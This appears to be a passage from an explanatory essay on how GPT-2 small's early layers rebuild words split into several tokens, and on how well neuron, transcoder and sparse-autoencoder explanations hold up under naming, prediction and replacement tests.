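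Findings in GPT-2 small itself mostly concern the first-layer heads that bring the pieces together. The model probably also has neurons that jointly encode n-grams, since its heads supply the necessary input, its neurons can compute the interaction, and Pythia 160M has the same number of neurons. A clean, dedicated neuron for a word like "sapiens" is less likely in a model this small. It is harder to infer from other models which layer does most of the encoding, because MLP0 in Pythia receives no information about earlier tokens.

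## How many layers it takes to build a whole word

Neurons that respond to "sapiens" help the rest of the model only if later layers can use their output. A whole-word representation is a vector at a word's last piece that later layers process much as they would a single token for the whole word. GPT-2 has no single token for " sapiens", so the vector at "iens" would have to represent the whole word.

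Attending to the right pieces is only a step towards building a whole word. After a layer-0 head copies " sap" to "iens", the residual stream could hold the two pieces separately for many layers before the model combines them into a word. The first-layer preference for " sap" is therefore consistent with the word being finished after layer 0 or after layer 7. Determining which is right requires testing the vector itself.

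### Deleting layers, decoding words and losing tokens

One crude test is to remove a layer and measure how much worse the model gets. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and also swapped neighbouring layers. Deleting layer 0 ruined every model's performance and made its predictions very uncertain. Changes to the middle layers did far less harm, and the models typically kept 72–95% of their original accuracy.

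From this and other evidence, Lad and colleagues proposed that inference has four stages: detokenization, building features, converting those features into predictions, and sharpening the predictions. They treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding and think the model starts joining nearby tokens immediately after it.

The deletion result fits the first half of that proposal, but it can't show where GPT-2 combines tokens into words. Deleting layer 0 removes both the extended embedding and the layer's attention, so GPT-2's performance would collapse even if it built no words there. Lad and colleagues describe the first layer as a function of the current token only, but this isn't strictly true of GPT-2, because its layer-0 heads already copy from earlier tokens.

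Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the vector at a word's last piece contains the whole word. Working mainly with Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, they inserted that vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. If the model then wrote out all the pieces, the vector must have contained the whole word in a usable form. This worked for 64% of multi-token words with vectors from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6% of words, it failed at every layer. Kaplan and colleagues call the set of words that a model can recover in this way its inner lexicon.

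They also found that in the first two or three layers, the last piece of a two-piece word attended to the piece before it much more than a single-token word attended to its predecessor. In later layers, it attended to that piece less. This is roughly what one would expect from the "switch" that Kamoda and colleagues were looking for in GPT-2, though the result comes from another model.

After that, MLPs seem to supply the word. Kaplan and colleagues split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then removed the MLP outputs at "ing" that a version of the logit lens decoded as "eating". The share of words that the lens could recover from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random MLP outputs made little difference. The test is partly circular, because the same lens chose the outputs and scored the result. A second test avoids this problem. The model had to name the capitals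 of countries whose names had been split in two. Removing the outputs that carried the country's name lowered accuracy from 88% to 41%, while removing random outputs lowered it to 74%.

If the model builds a new vector for the word, it may no longer need the pieces. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from the residual stream at one position. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last piece of a multi-token word or name, even for the piece at that position, but showed no such drop at other positions.

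Feucht and colleagues turned this drop into a score and used it to search 500 Wikipedia articles for units that the model treats as words. For Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the roughly 1,800 sequences they recovered were multi-token words or named entities, but the search found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. Erasure is therefore a poor detector of individual words. A failed linear probe also can't show what has replaced the pieces. The measurements cover only two Llama models.

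### Comparing a split word with its own token

All of these results are harder to interpret when a word's last piece is distinctive, because a model might recover "Berkeley" from "keley" alone, without combining it with "Ber". Busigin and Pinter designed their experiments so they could hold either piece fixed.

They started from words that have their own token, such as " table", and split them by force into " ta" and "ble". Running the model on both versions gives two vectors, one at "ble" and one at " table". Their cosine similarity near the end of the model is the word's canonicity:

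canonicity = cos(z_split, z_whole)

Busigin and Pinter measured it after the second-to-last layer (layer 30 in Llama2-7B) because the last layer reshapes the vectors for next-token prediction, which makes the comparison less informative.

When canonicity is high, the model generally behaves as if it had read the intact word. The model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% in the lowest fifth.

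A model can fail to rebuild a word even when the split looks natural to a reader. Llama2-7B predicts almost the same continuations after " ad" followed by "vanced" as after " advanced". But after " advance" followed by "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The model apparently fails to attach "d" to " advance" because "d" fits so many other words.

Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that canonicity has an inherent limit. A split word would be scored as a partial failure if the model represented it in a different direction from the intact word's vector, even if later layers could use that representation.

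### Two kinds of matched pair

Each pair consists of one split that the model puts together well and one that it doesn't. The two splits share a piece:

| Shared piece | Successful split | Failed split | What differs at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | " po" + "or" (canonicity 0.91) | " err" + "or" (0.48) | What attention brings from the first piece |
| First | " fo" + "lder" (0.94) | " fo" + "od" (0.51) | The current piece |

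In Llama2-7B there were 6,409 pairs with the same last piece and 6,254 with the same first piece. Busigin and Pinter copied one activation at a time from the successful run into the failed run, let the failed run continue, and measured how close it came to the successful word. For the first pair, they wanted to know whether the run on " err" and "or" would now end up near " poor". They reported the share of the difference that the patch made up:

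gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

In one set of runs on the pairs with the same last piece, the average similarity to the successful word was 0.44 before patching, 0.69 after patching and 0.91 for the successful split itself. The patch therefore closed 53% of the gap (0.25 / 0.47).

That patch replaced the output of attention in layer 1, the model's second block. No other single component closed as much of the gap. Patching attention in layer 0 had no effect, so the first layer of Llama2-7B seems to bring nothing useful from the first piece. Three heads in layer 1 closed 39% of the gap when patched together, and almost all of their effect came from the value vectors they copied from the first piece. These heads write a weak hint of the word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053 to the intact word's embedding.

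The patch also raised the share of cases in which the model's top prediction matched the intact word's, from 3.5% to 27.6%. An activation from an unrelated word gave only 3.9%, so the gain depends on which first piece the attention output came from. When Busigin and Pinter tried the same patch on ordinary pairs of words, such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed 6.2% of the gap on a comparable measure, against 50.8% for split words. Layer-1 attention therefore carries information between ordinary words too, but its effect was about eight times as large inside split words.

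The pairs with the same first piece give the opposite result. Attention brings nearly the same information from " fo" in both runs, and patching it closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the output of the layer-1 MLP closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention delivers the first piece and the MLP combines the pieces.

The MLP patch could work partly by transferring a fuller description of "lder" alone (its extended embedding), since "lder" and "od" already differ before the MLP runs. A useful control would be to patch in the MLP output at "lder" from a run with a different first piece. If that closed nearly as much of the gap, the original result would be weak evidence that the MLP combines pieces. Busigin and Pinter did try outputs from unrelated words, which closed 12% of the gap, but those words usually differed in both pieces.

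### A gradual response and the lookup question

Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLPs as retrieving words from a store. Busigin and Pinter dispute this based on an experiment in which they multiplied the layer-1 MLP's output at the last piece by a factor α between 0 and 4. Average canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, then declined. They argue that a discrete lookup would have produced a threshold or a step.

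The inference seems too strong. Scaling the output changes how much of a vector the model adds after the MLP has already computed it. Even if the MLP had fetched that vector from a perfect dictionary, adding more of it would move the total gradually. Suppose that the stream is (1, 0), the dictionary's entry is (0, 1), and the intact word points along (1, 1). The similarity is then

(1 + α) / √(2(1 + α²))

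| α | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.86 |

This invented lookup produces the same smooth rise and fall. The real measurement is taken 29 layers later, so the experiment shows that those layers respond smoothly to the size of the MLP's output, but not whether the MLP itself switches between stored words. Testing that would require changing the MLP's input gradually, for instance by blending what attention brings from " err" with what it brings from " po", and looking for a jump in the output.

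The two accounts are also closer than they first appear. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that a word can draw on several vectors and more than one layer.

Other results support an early role for the MLPs, whichever account is right. Zeroing the layer-1 MLP's output at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and removing the layer-0 MLP's output lowered it by a similar amount. Removing any single MLP's output beyond layer 3 had almost no effect.

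### Longer words and relays

Llama2-7B needs more layers to build a word with more pieces, though each extra piece soon adds fewer layers. Busigin and Pinter measured this by copying the entire residual stream at the last piece after each layer. When only the first piece differed, the patch closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words, layer 5 for three-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words.

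The number of layers needed depends on how far the differing piece is from the last one, as well as on the length of the word. When two three-piece splits differed in the middle piece instead of the first, the patch reached 80% by layer 3. The middle pieces apparently pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted the streams at all the middle positions of five-piece words, canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 21%, even though those positions held the same tokens in both runs. This drop was larger than the sum of the drops from corrupting each position separately, so the positions can partly substitute for one another.

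A model that used only layer 0 could not relay anything this way. Its heads could still copy every earlier piece directly to the last one, so relays aren't strictly necessary for a long word. But a head gathering five pieces at once must divide its attention among them.

### The slower build-up in GPT-2 Large and XL

Busigin and Pinter repeated the tests on twelve models and found both steps in all of them, but the timing differed greatly between models. The models that finished early encode position differently from GPT-2.

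GPT-2 has a table of learned position embeddings, while Llama, Pythia and several others use rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so their dot product depends directly on the distance between them. BLOOM-7B1 was the only model in the comparison to use a third method, ALiBi, which subtracts a larger penalty from the attention score as the distance grows.

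| Model | Layers | Positions | Gap closed after layer 1 | 80% closed by, two pieces | 80% closed by, three pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 28 | Rotary | 82.8% | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
| Llama2-7B | 32 | Rotary | 60.5% | Layer 2 | Layer 5 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | Rotary | 74.0% | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 30 | ALiBi | 51.0% | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 24 | Learned | 4.0% | Layer 5 | Layer 8 |
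| OPT-1.3B | 24 | Learned | 25.8% | Layer 7 | Layer 10 |
| OPT-6.7B | 32 | Learned | 15.7% | Layer 10 | Layer 13 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | Learned | 2.3% | Layer 7 | Layer 13 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Learned | 2.3% | Layer 7 | Layer 14 |

These figures come from patching the whole residual stream at the last piece, using pairs that share that piece. The right comparison for GPT-2's 2.3% is therefore Llama2-7B's 60.5%, not the 53% for Llama2-7B's attention output alone.

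The contrast is large even allowing for the longer process in GPT-2. If layers 0 to 7 contributed equally to closing 80% of the gap, the first two would close about 20% of the gap. In GPT-2 Large and XL, they close about a tenth as much.

The 2.3% after layer 1 shows that the first two layers don't settle which word it is, but they may have begun to move information about the first piece to the last one. The patch replaces the stream only at "or". The failed run still has " err" at the earlier position, and heads in later layers can read it and pull the result back towards " error". In Llama2-7B the patched stream mostly survives because the model has nearly finished reading from the first piece. In the models with learned positions, the first piece's stream remained important through layers 5 to 8.

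### Why learned positions might take longer

Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative position can pick out the previous piece sharply and copy it in one step. A model with learned positions first has to work out from two absolute positions that one token comes just before the other, which would spread the copying over several layers. They call the hypothesis untested.

The pattern across models suggests that the type of position encoding may matter. GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-1.3B used the same training data, tokenizer and activation function, but GPT-J, which uses rotary positions, closed 82.8% of the gap after layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which doesn't, closed 4.0%. GPT-J is also more than four times as large, but size is unlikely to be the main reason, because Pythia-410M is smaller than both and still closed 74.0%.

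The weights of GPT-2 small make the strong form of the hypothesis doubtful, because its first layer already favours nearby tokens. A single head can calculate distance from absolute positions if the position rows contain waves, since

cos(ωi) · cos(ωj) + sin(ωi) · sin(ωj) = cos(ω(i − j))

The left side is a dot product between a vector available at position i and one available at position j, and the right side depends only on the distance between i and j. Kamoda and colleagues compare the waves in GPT-2's position terms to rotary encoding. So a model with learned position embeddings doesn't necessarily need several layers to recover distance.

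However, it may recover distance too imprecisely. A head can favour the last few tokens more easily than it can single out the one immediately before, and if it spreads its attention over five tokens, it passes on a weaker copy of the piece it needs. The hypothesis is more plausible in this weaker form.

Even then, the experiment isn't an ideal test of it, because Busigin and Pinter patched words in isolation, with only a start marker in front. At the last piece of a two-piece word, a head can attend to just three positions, so a broad preference for nearby tokens can't spread its attention over dozens of irrelevant ones. The start marker could still take much of the attention, because the first position in GPT-2 can act as an attention sink. If this explains some of the delay, GPT-2 should combine the pieces of the same words in earlier layers when the words appear in the middle of a paragraph.

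Tied embeddings are another possible cause. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo have them and Pythia doesn't, and early layers contributed less in the tied models that Lopardo and colleagues studied. Tying can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-2B, which has tied embeddings and rotary positions, reached 80% by layer 2. Every model in the GPT-2 family has both learned positions and tied embeddings, so the comparison across models can't separate the two causes there. Separating them would take two models trained alike except for how they encode position.

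### What this implies for GPT-2 small

Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that detokenization also happens after the first layer, but suggest that they may still have captured its main mechanism there because GPT-2 small has only 12 layers. The results for the larger GPT-2 models are evidence against this if "main mechanism" means the whole process of building a word, but much weaker evidence if it means selecting the right pieces, which the layer 0 weights show.

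Busigin and Pinter did not test GPT-2 small, and extrapolating from larger models gives conflicting estimates. GPT-2 Large, with 36 layers, and GPT-2 XL, with 48, both take eight layers to reach 80% for two-piece words. If the number of layers stays constant across model sizes, GPT-2 small would also need eight layers (0 to 7), two thirds of the model. If the fraction stays constant instead, it would need only two or three of its 12 layers, and the word would be mostly complete by layer 1 or 2.

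Results from other model families conflict on whether building a word takes a fixed number of layers or a fixed fraction of them. Pythia models with 16, 24 and 32 layers all reached 80% by layer 3, which suggests a fixed number. The two OPT models each took about a third of their layers, which suggests a fixed fraction and would put GPT-2 small at layer 3.

The number of layers needed to build a longer word can't be the same in every GPT-2 model. GPT-2 Large and XL take until layer 13 or 14 to join a word split into three pieces, but GPT-2 small's last layer is layer 11. Either the small model joins these words in fewer layers or it never joins them as completely. The second is plausible because the small model has fewer neurons and less capacity to store rare words.

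GPT-2 small has probably not finished building two-piece words after layer 0, since none of these extrapolations ends there and none of the twelve models reached 80% before layer 1. It is unknown how much of the remaining work happens in layers 1 and 2 and how much in later layers. The experiment would be easy to run on GPT-2 small, because all GPT-2 models share a tokenizer and the same 7,521 single-token words could be used.

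The result would still leave out the words that need detokenization most. Canonicity requires a single-token version of the word, so Busigin and Pinter could study only words that the tokenizer normally leaves whole. In GPT-2's training data, " table" almost never appeared as " ta" and "ble", but " sapiens" always appeared as " sap" and "iens". This familiarity might let GPT-2 join the tokenizer's usual pieces in earlier layers. But words that the tokenizer splits tend to be rarer, so GPT-2 was trained on fewer examples of them overall.

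Weak evidence from Llama2-7B suggests that natural words are rebuilt in earlier layers than artificially split ones. Kaplan and colleagues recovered natural words best from layers 5 to 7 and artificially split words best around layer 15. They used a different decoding method for each group, though, so the methods may explain the difference.

Comparing two natural words with the same ending would avoid the need for a single-token version. GPT-2 splits both " sapiens" and "Aliens" so that the last token is "iens". Copying the residual stream at "iens" from one word to the other, one layer at a time, would show the first layer at which the copy makes GPT-2 small continue the text as if it contained the other word.

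## How well the early layers are understood, by three tests

Finding out what a neuron responds to, or what goes wrong without it, explains only part of what it does. One can hold an explanation of a neuron, a head or a whole layer to three standards, each stricter than the last:

| Test | Procedure | The explanation passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Describe the text that activates the component most | The description fits those examples |
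| Prediction | Use only the description to estimate activations on new text | The estimates match the real activations |
| Replacement | Put the estimates into the model in place of the real activations | The model's predictions hardly change |

Most of the evidence about word neurons in early layers comes from naming them. Gibson went further with contextual neurons by predicting what the averaging heads contribute to them, with errors of about ±0.5 in places.

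### One neuron under all three tests

In the earlier invented example of superposition, neuron A outputs 3 at the end of "prime factors" and 2 at the end of "social security". Neurons B and C also output 2 at "social security". Suppose that a later component detects "social security" when the three outputs add up to more than 5. Suppose also that the two phrases are equally rare and that neuron A responds to nothing else.

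Neuron A's strongest activations are all on the phrase "prime factors", so someone who looks only at those describes the neuron as a detector of that phrase, and this description passes the naming test.

For the prediction test, let the description predict 3 at every "prime factors" and 0 everywhere else. Its correlation with the real activations is

r = 3 / √(3² + 2²) = 0.83

This is high, even though the description misses half of the places where the neuron fires.

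In the replacement test, neuron A outputs 0 at "social security". The sum falls from 6 to 4, and the later component no longer detects the phrase. The average loss might barely change because the phrase is rare, so a replacement test should also measure the effect in the cases where the component matters.

Some real neurons are difficult even to name. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing language models' neurons and features, shows two machine-written labels for neuron 0 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small. GPT-4-turbo described it as responding to names of people and places, and GPT-5 to a particular basketball player and patterns of repeated numerals. Both could be partly right if the neuron responds to several unrelated things. For neuron 2771 in the same layer, GPT-4-turbo found no pattern. None of these labels has a score, so we don't know how well they would predict the neurons' activations.

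### Automated explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons

The largest early attempt at naming and prediction came from OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure for each neuron:

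1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and select the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 these passages with the neuron's activations and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and have it estimate the neuron's activation at each token of some evaluation text.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between estimated and real activations.

The score depends on the evaluation text. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample may contain few activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random passages and passages that activate the neuron strongly. This mixture gives more information about what the neuron does when it is very active, but less about its weaker activations.

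The scores were generally low and fell with depth. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the work, reports that just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and that most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. The method also did worse on larger models, which OpenAI thought might be because later layers are harder to explain.

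The decline in scores with depth fits the idea that early neurons depend more on the current token. An explanation such as "fires on 'school'" is easy to write and to apply, whereas a neuron that responds to an argument's structure needs a longer description. But the scores depend on GPT-4's ability as well as the neuron's simplicity. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and scores improved when it revised its explanations after considering possible counterexamples. A neuron with a low score could have a simple role that GPT-4 missed, or several roles that no short description could cover.

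Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that are easier to explain than single neurons. They alternated between having GPT-4 explain a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the explanation better. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. One would expect this if features are spread over several neurons. But because the search selects directions for being explainable, it could find a few clear ones in a layer that remains mostly unexplained. The score also doesn't show whether later layers use these directions.

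### From prediction to cause

Bills and colleagues also defined a score for the replacement test. It compares the model's next-token predictions when the neuron keeps its real activations, when these are replaced with the activations GPT-4 estimated from the explanation, and when the neuron is fixed at its average activation.

ablation score = 1 − D(estimated, real) / D(average, real)

Here D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, averaged over the text. A score of 1 means the estimates leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 means they do no better than a constant. The score took a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable proxy.

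Huang and colleagues were less convinced by the explanations. Their paper, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), treats each explanation as claiming both that the neuron is active on all text that mentions a concept and on no other text, and that the neuron has a causal role in how the model handles it. To test the causal claim for a neuron said to represent years, for example, one replaces its activation with the value from an input about another year and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

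Even the explanations rated most confidently had high error rates and little or no causal effect. The audit covered only the top 0.6% of neurons, which would be about 1,800, so the many weak explanations in the full set can't explain this result.

A neuron's description may still be correct even if changing the neuron has no measured effect. If several neurons represent a year together, changing one may do little, just as ablating one MLP may do little when others compensate. Huang and colleagues question whether single neurons are the right unit to explain and whether ordinary language is precise enough to explain them.

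Later work made prediction tests much cheaper and applied them to the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). A language model can judge which passages activate a feature, or whether the right tokens are highlighted in a passage, instead of estimating an activation for every token. EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. Like the correlation score, these judgments test how well an explanation predicts activations, without changing the model.

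### Transcoders as a replacement for the MLP

Replacing a whole layer requires something that computes an output for every possible input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained such replacements for the MLPs of GPT-2 small. A transcoder is a wider MLP in which only a few units are active at a time:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

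The input x is what the original MLP reads after LayerNorm. Each number in f(x) is the activation of one feature, and W_dec holds the vector that each feature writes. Training minimizes

|MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ Σ f(x)

where the squared error keeps the output close to the real MLP's and the λ term penalizes total activation, so that few features fire. For GPT-2 small, each transcoder has 32 × 768 = 24,576 features.

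To measure accuracy, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the MLP with the transcoder and recorded how much the next-token loss rose on 3.2 million tokens of OpenWebText. With the same number of active features, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP's output. The study's main comparison is between methods and models, so it does not show whether MLP0 is easier to replace than later MLPs.

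They do describe the features of MLP0. They multiplied each feature's input vector by W_E to get the amount that each token in the vocabulary adds directly to the feature. The top tokens for one MLP0 feature were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. A single feature can thus add the same information to many tokens. MLP0 would need this kind of sharing to extend the embedding with fewer weights than a table.

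According to Dunefsky and colleagues, MLP0 features tend to respond to single tokens. They tested their method by working out what a later feature does without seeing the text that activates it. The active MLP0 features revealed so much of that text that the researchers barred themselves from using them in six of the case studies. In another case study, they used layer-0 features for semicolons, years, opening parentheses and surnames to correctly identify a layer-8 feature that responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

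Multiplying a feature by W_E only shows how it depends on the current token, though. A feature that required both " sap" and "iens" would have "iens" among its top tokens, but " sap" wouldn't appear in the list because its contribution arrives through the attention heads. So the lists could make MLP0 look more like a set of single-token features than it is.

"Tend to be" also gives no percentage. Dunefsky and colleagues did count such features by hand, but in layer 15 of Pythia-410M. Of the 50 transcoder features they examined, 41 were interpretable, and only 6 of those responded to one or two particular tokens regardless of context. The same count for 50 features from MLP0, using full passages as well as the token lists, would give a rough share for GPT-2 small.

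### Replacing attention layer by layer

There are loss figures for every layer of GPT-2 small in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues. They replaced each layer's attention output with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and calculated

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_normal) / (L_zero − L_normal)

L_SAE is the model's loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is its loss with the attention output set to zero. Two of the researchers also examined 30 random features per layer, excluding those that almost never fired, and judged whether each had a clear explanation.

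| Layer | Average active features | Loss recovered | Interpretable features | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
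| 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |

Layer 0 recovers the most loss with the fewest features, but layers 2 and 4 match it in the naming test. The features that Kissane and colleagues link most closely to heads in layers 0 to 3 are mainly for single tokens and bigrams, though this is again a general description, not a count.

The 99% is also less impressive than it looks, because each layer's percentage is relative to how much the loss rises when that layer's attention is zeroed. If that rise were 3.0 in layer 0 and 0.05 in layer 8 (invented figures), the missing 1% in layer 0 would add 0.03 to the loss, while the missing 24% in layer 8 would add only 0.012. Kissane and colleagues give the same warning about comparing different parts of a model and recommend recording the raw losses as well.

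An average can also hide failures on particular tasks, such as the weakened preference for the right name in the sentences about Mary and John. Text length may matter too, because Kissane and colleagues trained the autoencoders on passages of 128 tokens, while GPT-2 small accepts up to 1,024. Head 5 detects duplicates throughout the text, so its output could be harder to reconstruct in longer passages.

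Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, instead trained twelve autoencoders on the residual stream, each with about 25,000 features and trained on 300 million tokens. The numbering can mislead, because the autoencoder for "layer 0" reads the stream before layer 0 has run. It reconstructs only token and position embeddings, so even a perfect score wouldn't be evidence about MLP0. The relevant autoencoder is the one for layer 1, which reads the stream after layer 0 has written to it.

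The residual-stream reconstruction includes the token embedding from W_E and the outputs of the layer-0 heads as well as MLP0's output, so its accuracy doesn't show how well each of the three is reconstructed. Loss recovered is particularly inflated here, because its baseline zeroes the entire residual stream, which raises the loss far more than zeroing one attention layer.

### Why an accurate replacement can remain unexplained

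An exact copy of MLP0 would replace it perfectly but explain nothing. A transcoder is easier to read than a copy because few of its features are active at once, but it is much larger. It has 24,576 features, each with 768 input weights, a bias and 768 output weights, which comes to about 37.8 million parameters, eight times as many as MLP0.

Its accuracy comes from those parameters, not from the labels people give the features. Testing the labels would require predicting every feature's activation from its label and running the model on the predictions. This is hard because small errors add up across features. If each label wrongly predicted activity on just one token in a thousand, the 24,576 features would produce about 25 false activations at every token, more than the number of features normally active in any layer of the table above.

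Some features may also be products of the training method. On the greater-than task, Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the most variable features of the layer-10 transcoder. With fewer than 24 features kept, these did better than the same number of MLP neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, apparently because it raised all years about equally. A handful of features recovered most of the model's ability, but the transcoder never recovered all of it.

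### Replacing MLP0 with a table

If MLP0 mainly describes the current token, as the extended embedding claim implies, a table with one fixed vector per token should be able to replace it. This replacement would be simpler and need no learned features. No one seems to have published this test for GPT-2 small with the resulting loss.

McDougall and colleagues came close to testing whether a lookup table could replace MLP0 when they recomputed one late head's attention from effective embeddings. In *L3*, Tseng and De Sa (2026) build new models with lookup layers, in which each token selects its own set of learned embeddings. These models have the tables from the start of training, so they can't show whether a table could replace MLP0 in a model trained without one.

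The table could contain the effective embeddings E(t), but a fairer choice is the average output for each token in ordinary text:

T(t) = average of MLP0(i) over all positions i where tᵢ = t

This table has the smallest squared error of any table with one vector per token, measured on the text used to build it. It also includes the usual effects of position and of heads such as head 1, which pass on a copy of the current token. Rare tokens would have too few examples for a reliable average, so E(t) could replace the average for those tokens.

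Bills and colleagues applied the same idea to single neurons in one of their baselines, which predicts a neuron's activation from its average for the current token. Since MLP0 adds up its neurons' output vectors, weighted by their activations, using those per-token averages for all 3,072 neurons would give exactly T(t). But a neuron-by-neuron prediction score doesn't measure what happens to the model when all the activations are replaced with their averages at once.

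One would then run GPT-2 small on new text with T(tᵢ) in place of MLP0(i) at every position, and compare its loss with the normal loss and with the loss when MLP0 always outputs the same overall average:

share kept = (L_average − L_table) / (L_average − L_normal)

The raw increase in loss and the KL divergence from the normal predictions should accompany this figure. A transcoder for MLP0 would be a useful comparison because it is almost the same size as the table, which has 38.6 million numbers. If the transcoder did much better, the advantage would probably come from its access to context.

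A small increase in loss would support the extended embedding claim, but a single average would be weak evidence about detokenization. To test detokenization, one should measure the increase separately after the last pieces of split words, such as "iens" in " sapiens", and after common single-token words. A second table could then also use the preceding token, at least for pairs frequent enough to average. If this table removed most of the extra loss after split words, MLP0's response to neighbouring pieces would affect the model's predictions. If the single-token table did as well as the second table after split words, either the words would be recoverable from their last pieces alone or later layers would join the pieces. Later layers could do so because the layer-0 heads would still bring " sap" to the position of "iens".

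Even a table that left the loss unchanged would explain only part of MLP0. It would show that the output depends on the current token, but each of its 50,257 rows would still be a list of 768 uninterpreted numbers.

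## Why the account does not extend to deeper layers

GPT-2 small's other eleven layers have the same kinds of parts as layer 0, and their weights are just as public. But researchers can't describe layer 6 in terms of tokens the way they can describe much of layer 0. There are four plausible reasons:

1. Researchers can list the possible inputs to layer 0, but later layers have too many.
2. Layer 0's weights act directly on token embeddings, while a later neuron reads a sum of many earlier outputs.
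3. Any simplified description of an early layer contains small errors, which may matter to the layers that read it.
4. Later features depend on meaning and context, so no list of words can confirm what they represent.

Some of these obstacles would face any method, and others may only reflect the methods that exist so far.

### Counting the possible inputs

The table MLP0(W_E) has a row for every token in the vocabulary, so anyone can check a claim about it against every token. This soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. The figures below are for a computer that calculates a million MLP outputs per second and stores each one as 768 four-byte numbers.

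| Input | Possible inputs | Time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 50,257 | 0.05 seconds | 154 megabytes |
| Two tokens | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes | 7.8 terabytes |
| Three tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4 years | 390 petabytes |
| Four tokens | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 200,000 years | 20 million petabytes |

MLP0's input can also depend on as many as 1,024 tokens, but it is still manageable to analyze because the layer-0 heads add up vectors that each come from one token and its position. Setting aside LayerNorm and the attention weights, one can list each token's contribution without listing whole texts. The attention scores depend on pairs of tokens, and Kamoda and colleagues could calculate the token part of the score for any pair.

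The account stops working in layer 1. By then MLP0 has added its output to the residual stream, and the output at "iens" may depend on " sap" and "iens" jointly. Because the MLP is nonlinear, that output doesn't split into one part per token. When a layer-1 head combines such vectors from two positions, the result can depend on four tokens, and the output of the layer-1 MLP can depend on all four jointly.

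There are too many possible inputs to check them all, although most four-token sequences never occur in text. People can still understand something without checking every case, just as someone who knows the rules of addition doesn't need to try every sum. Some components in deep layers can also be tested on every token. McDougall and colleagues did this for head 7 in layer 10, using each token's effective embedding, and it worked because the head responds largely to single tokens. For components that respond to longer combinations, a complete table is impractical, so an explanation needs a rule that covers many combinations.

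### Translating a deeper neuron's weights into words

In layer 0, wᵤ · e(t) is what token t adds directly to the input of neuron u, ignoring LayerNorm. The input to a neuron in layer 6 is

wᵤ · (token and position embeddings + 84 head outputs + 6 MLP outputs) + bᵤ

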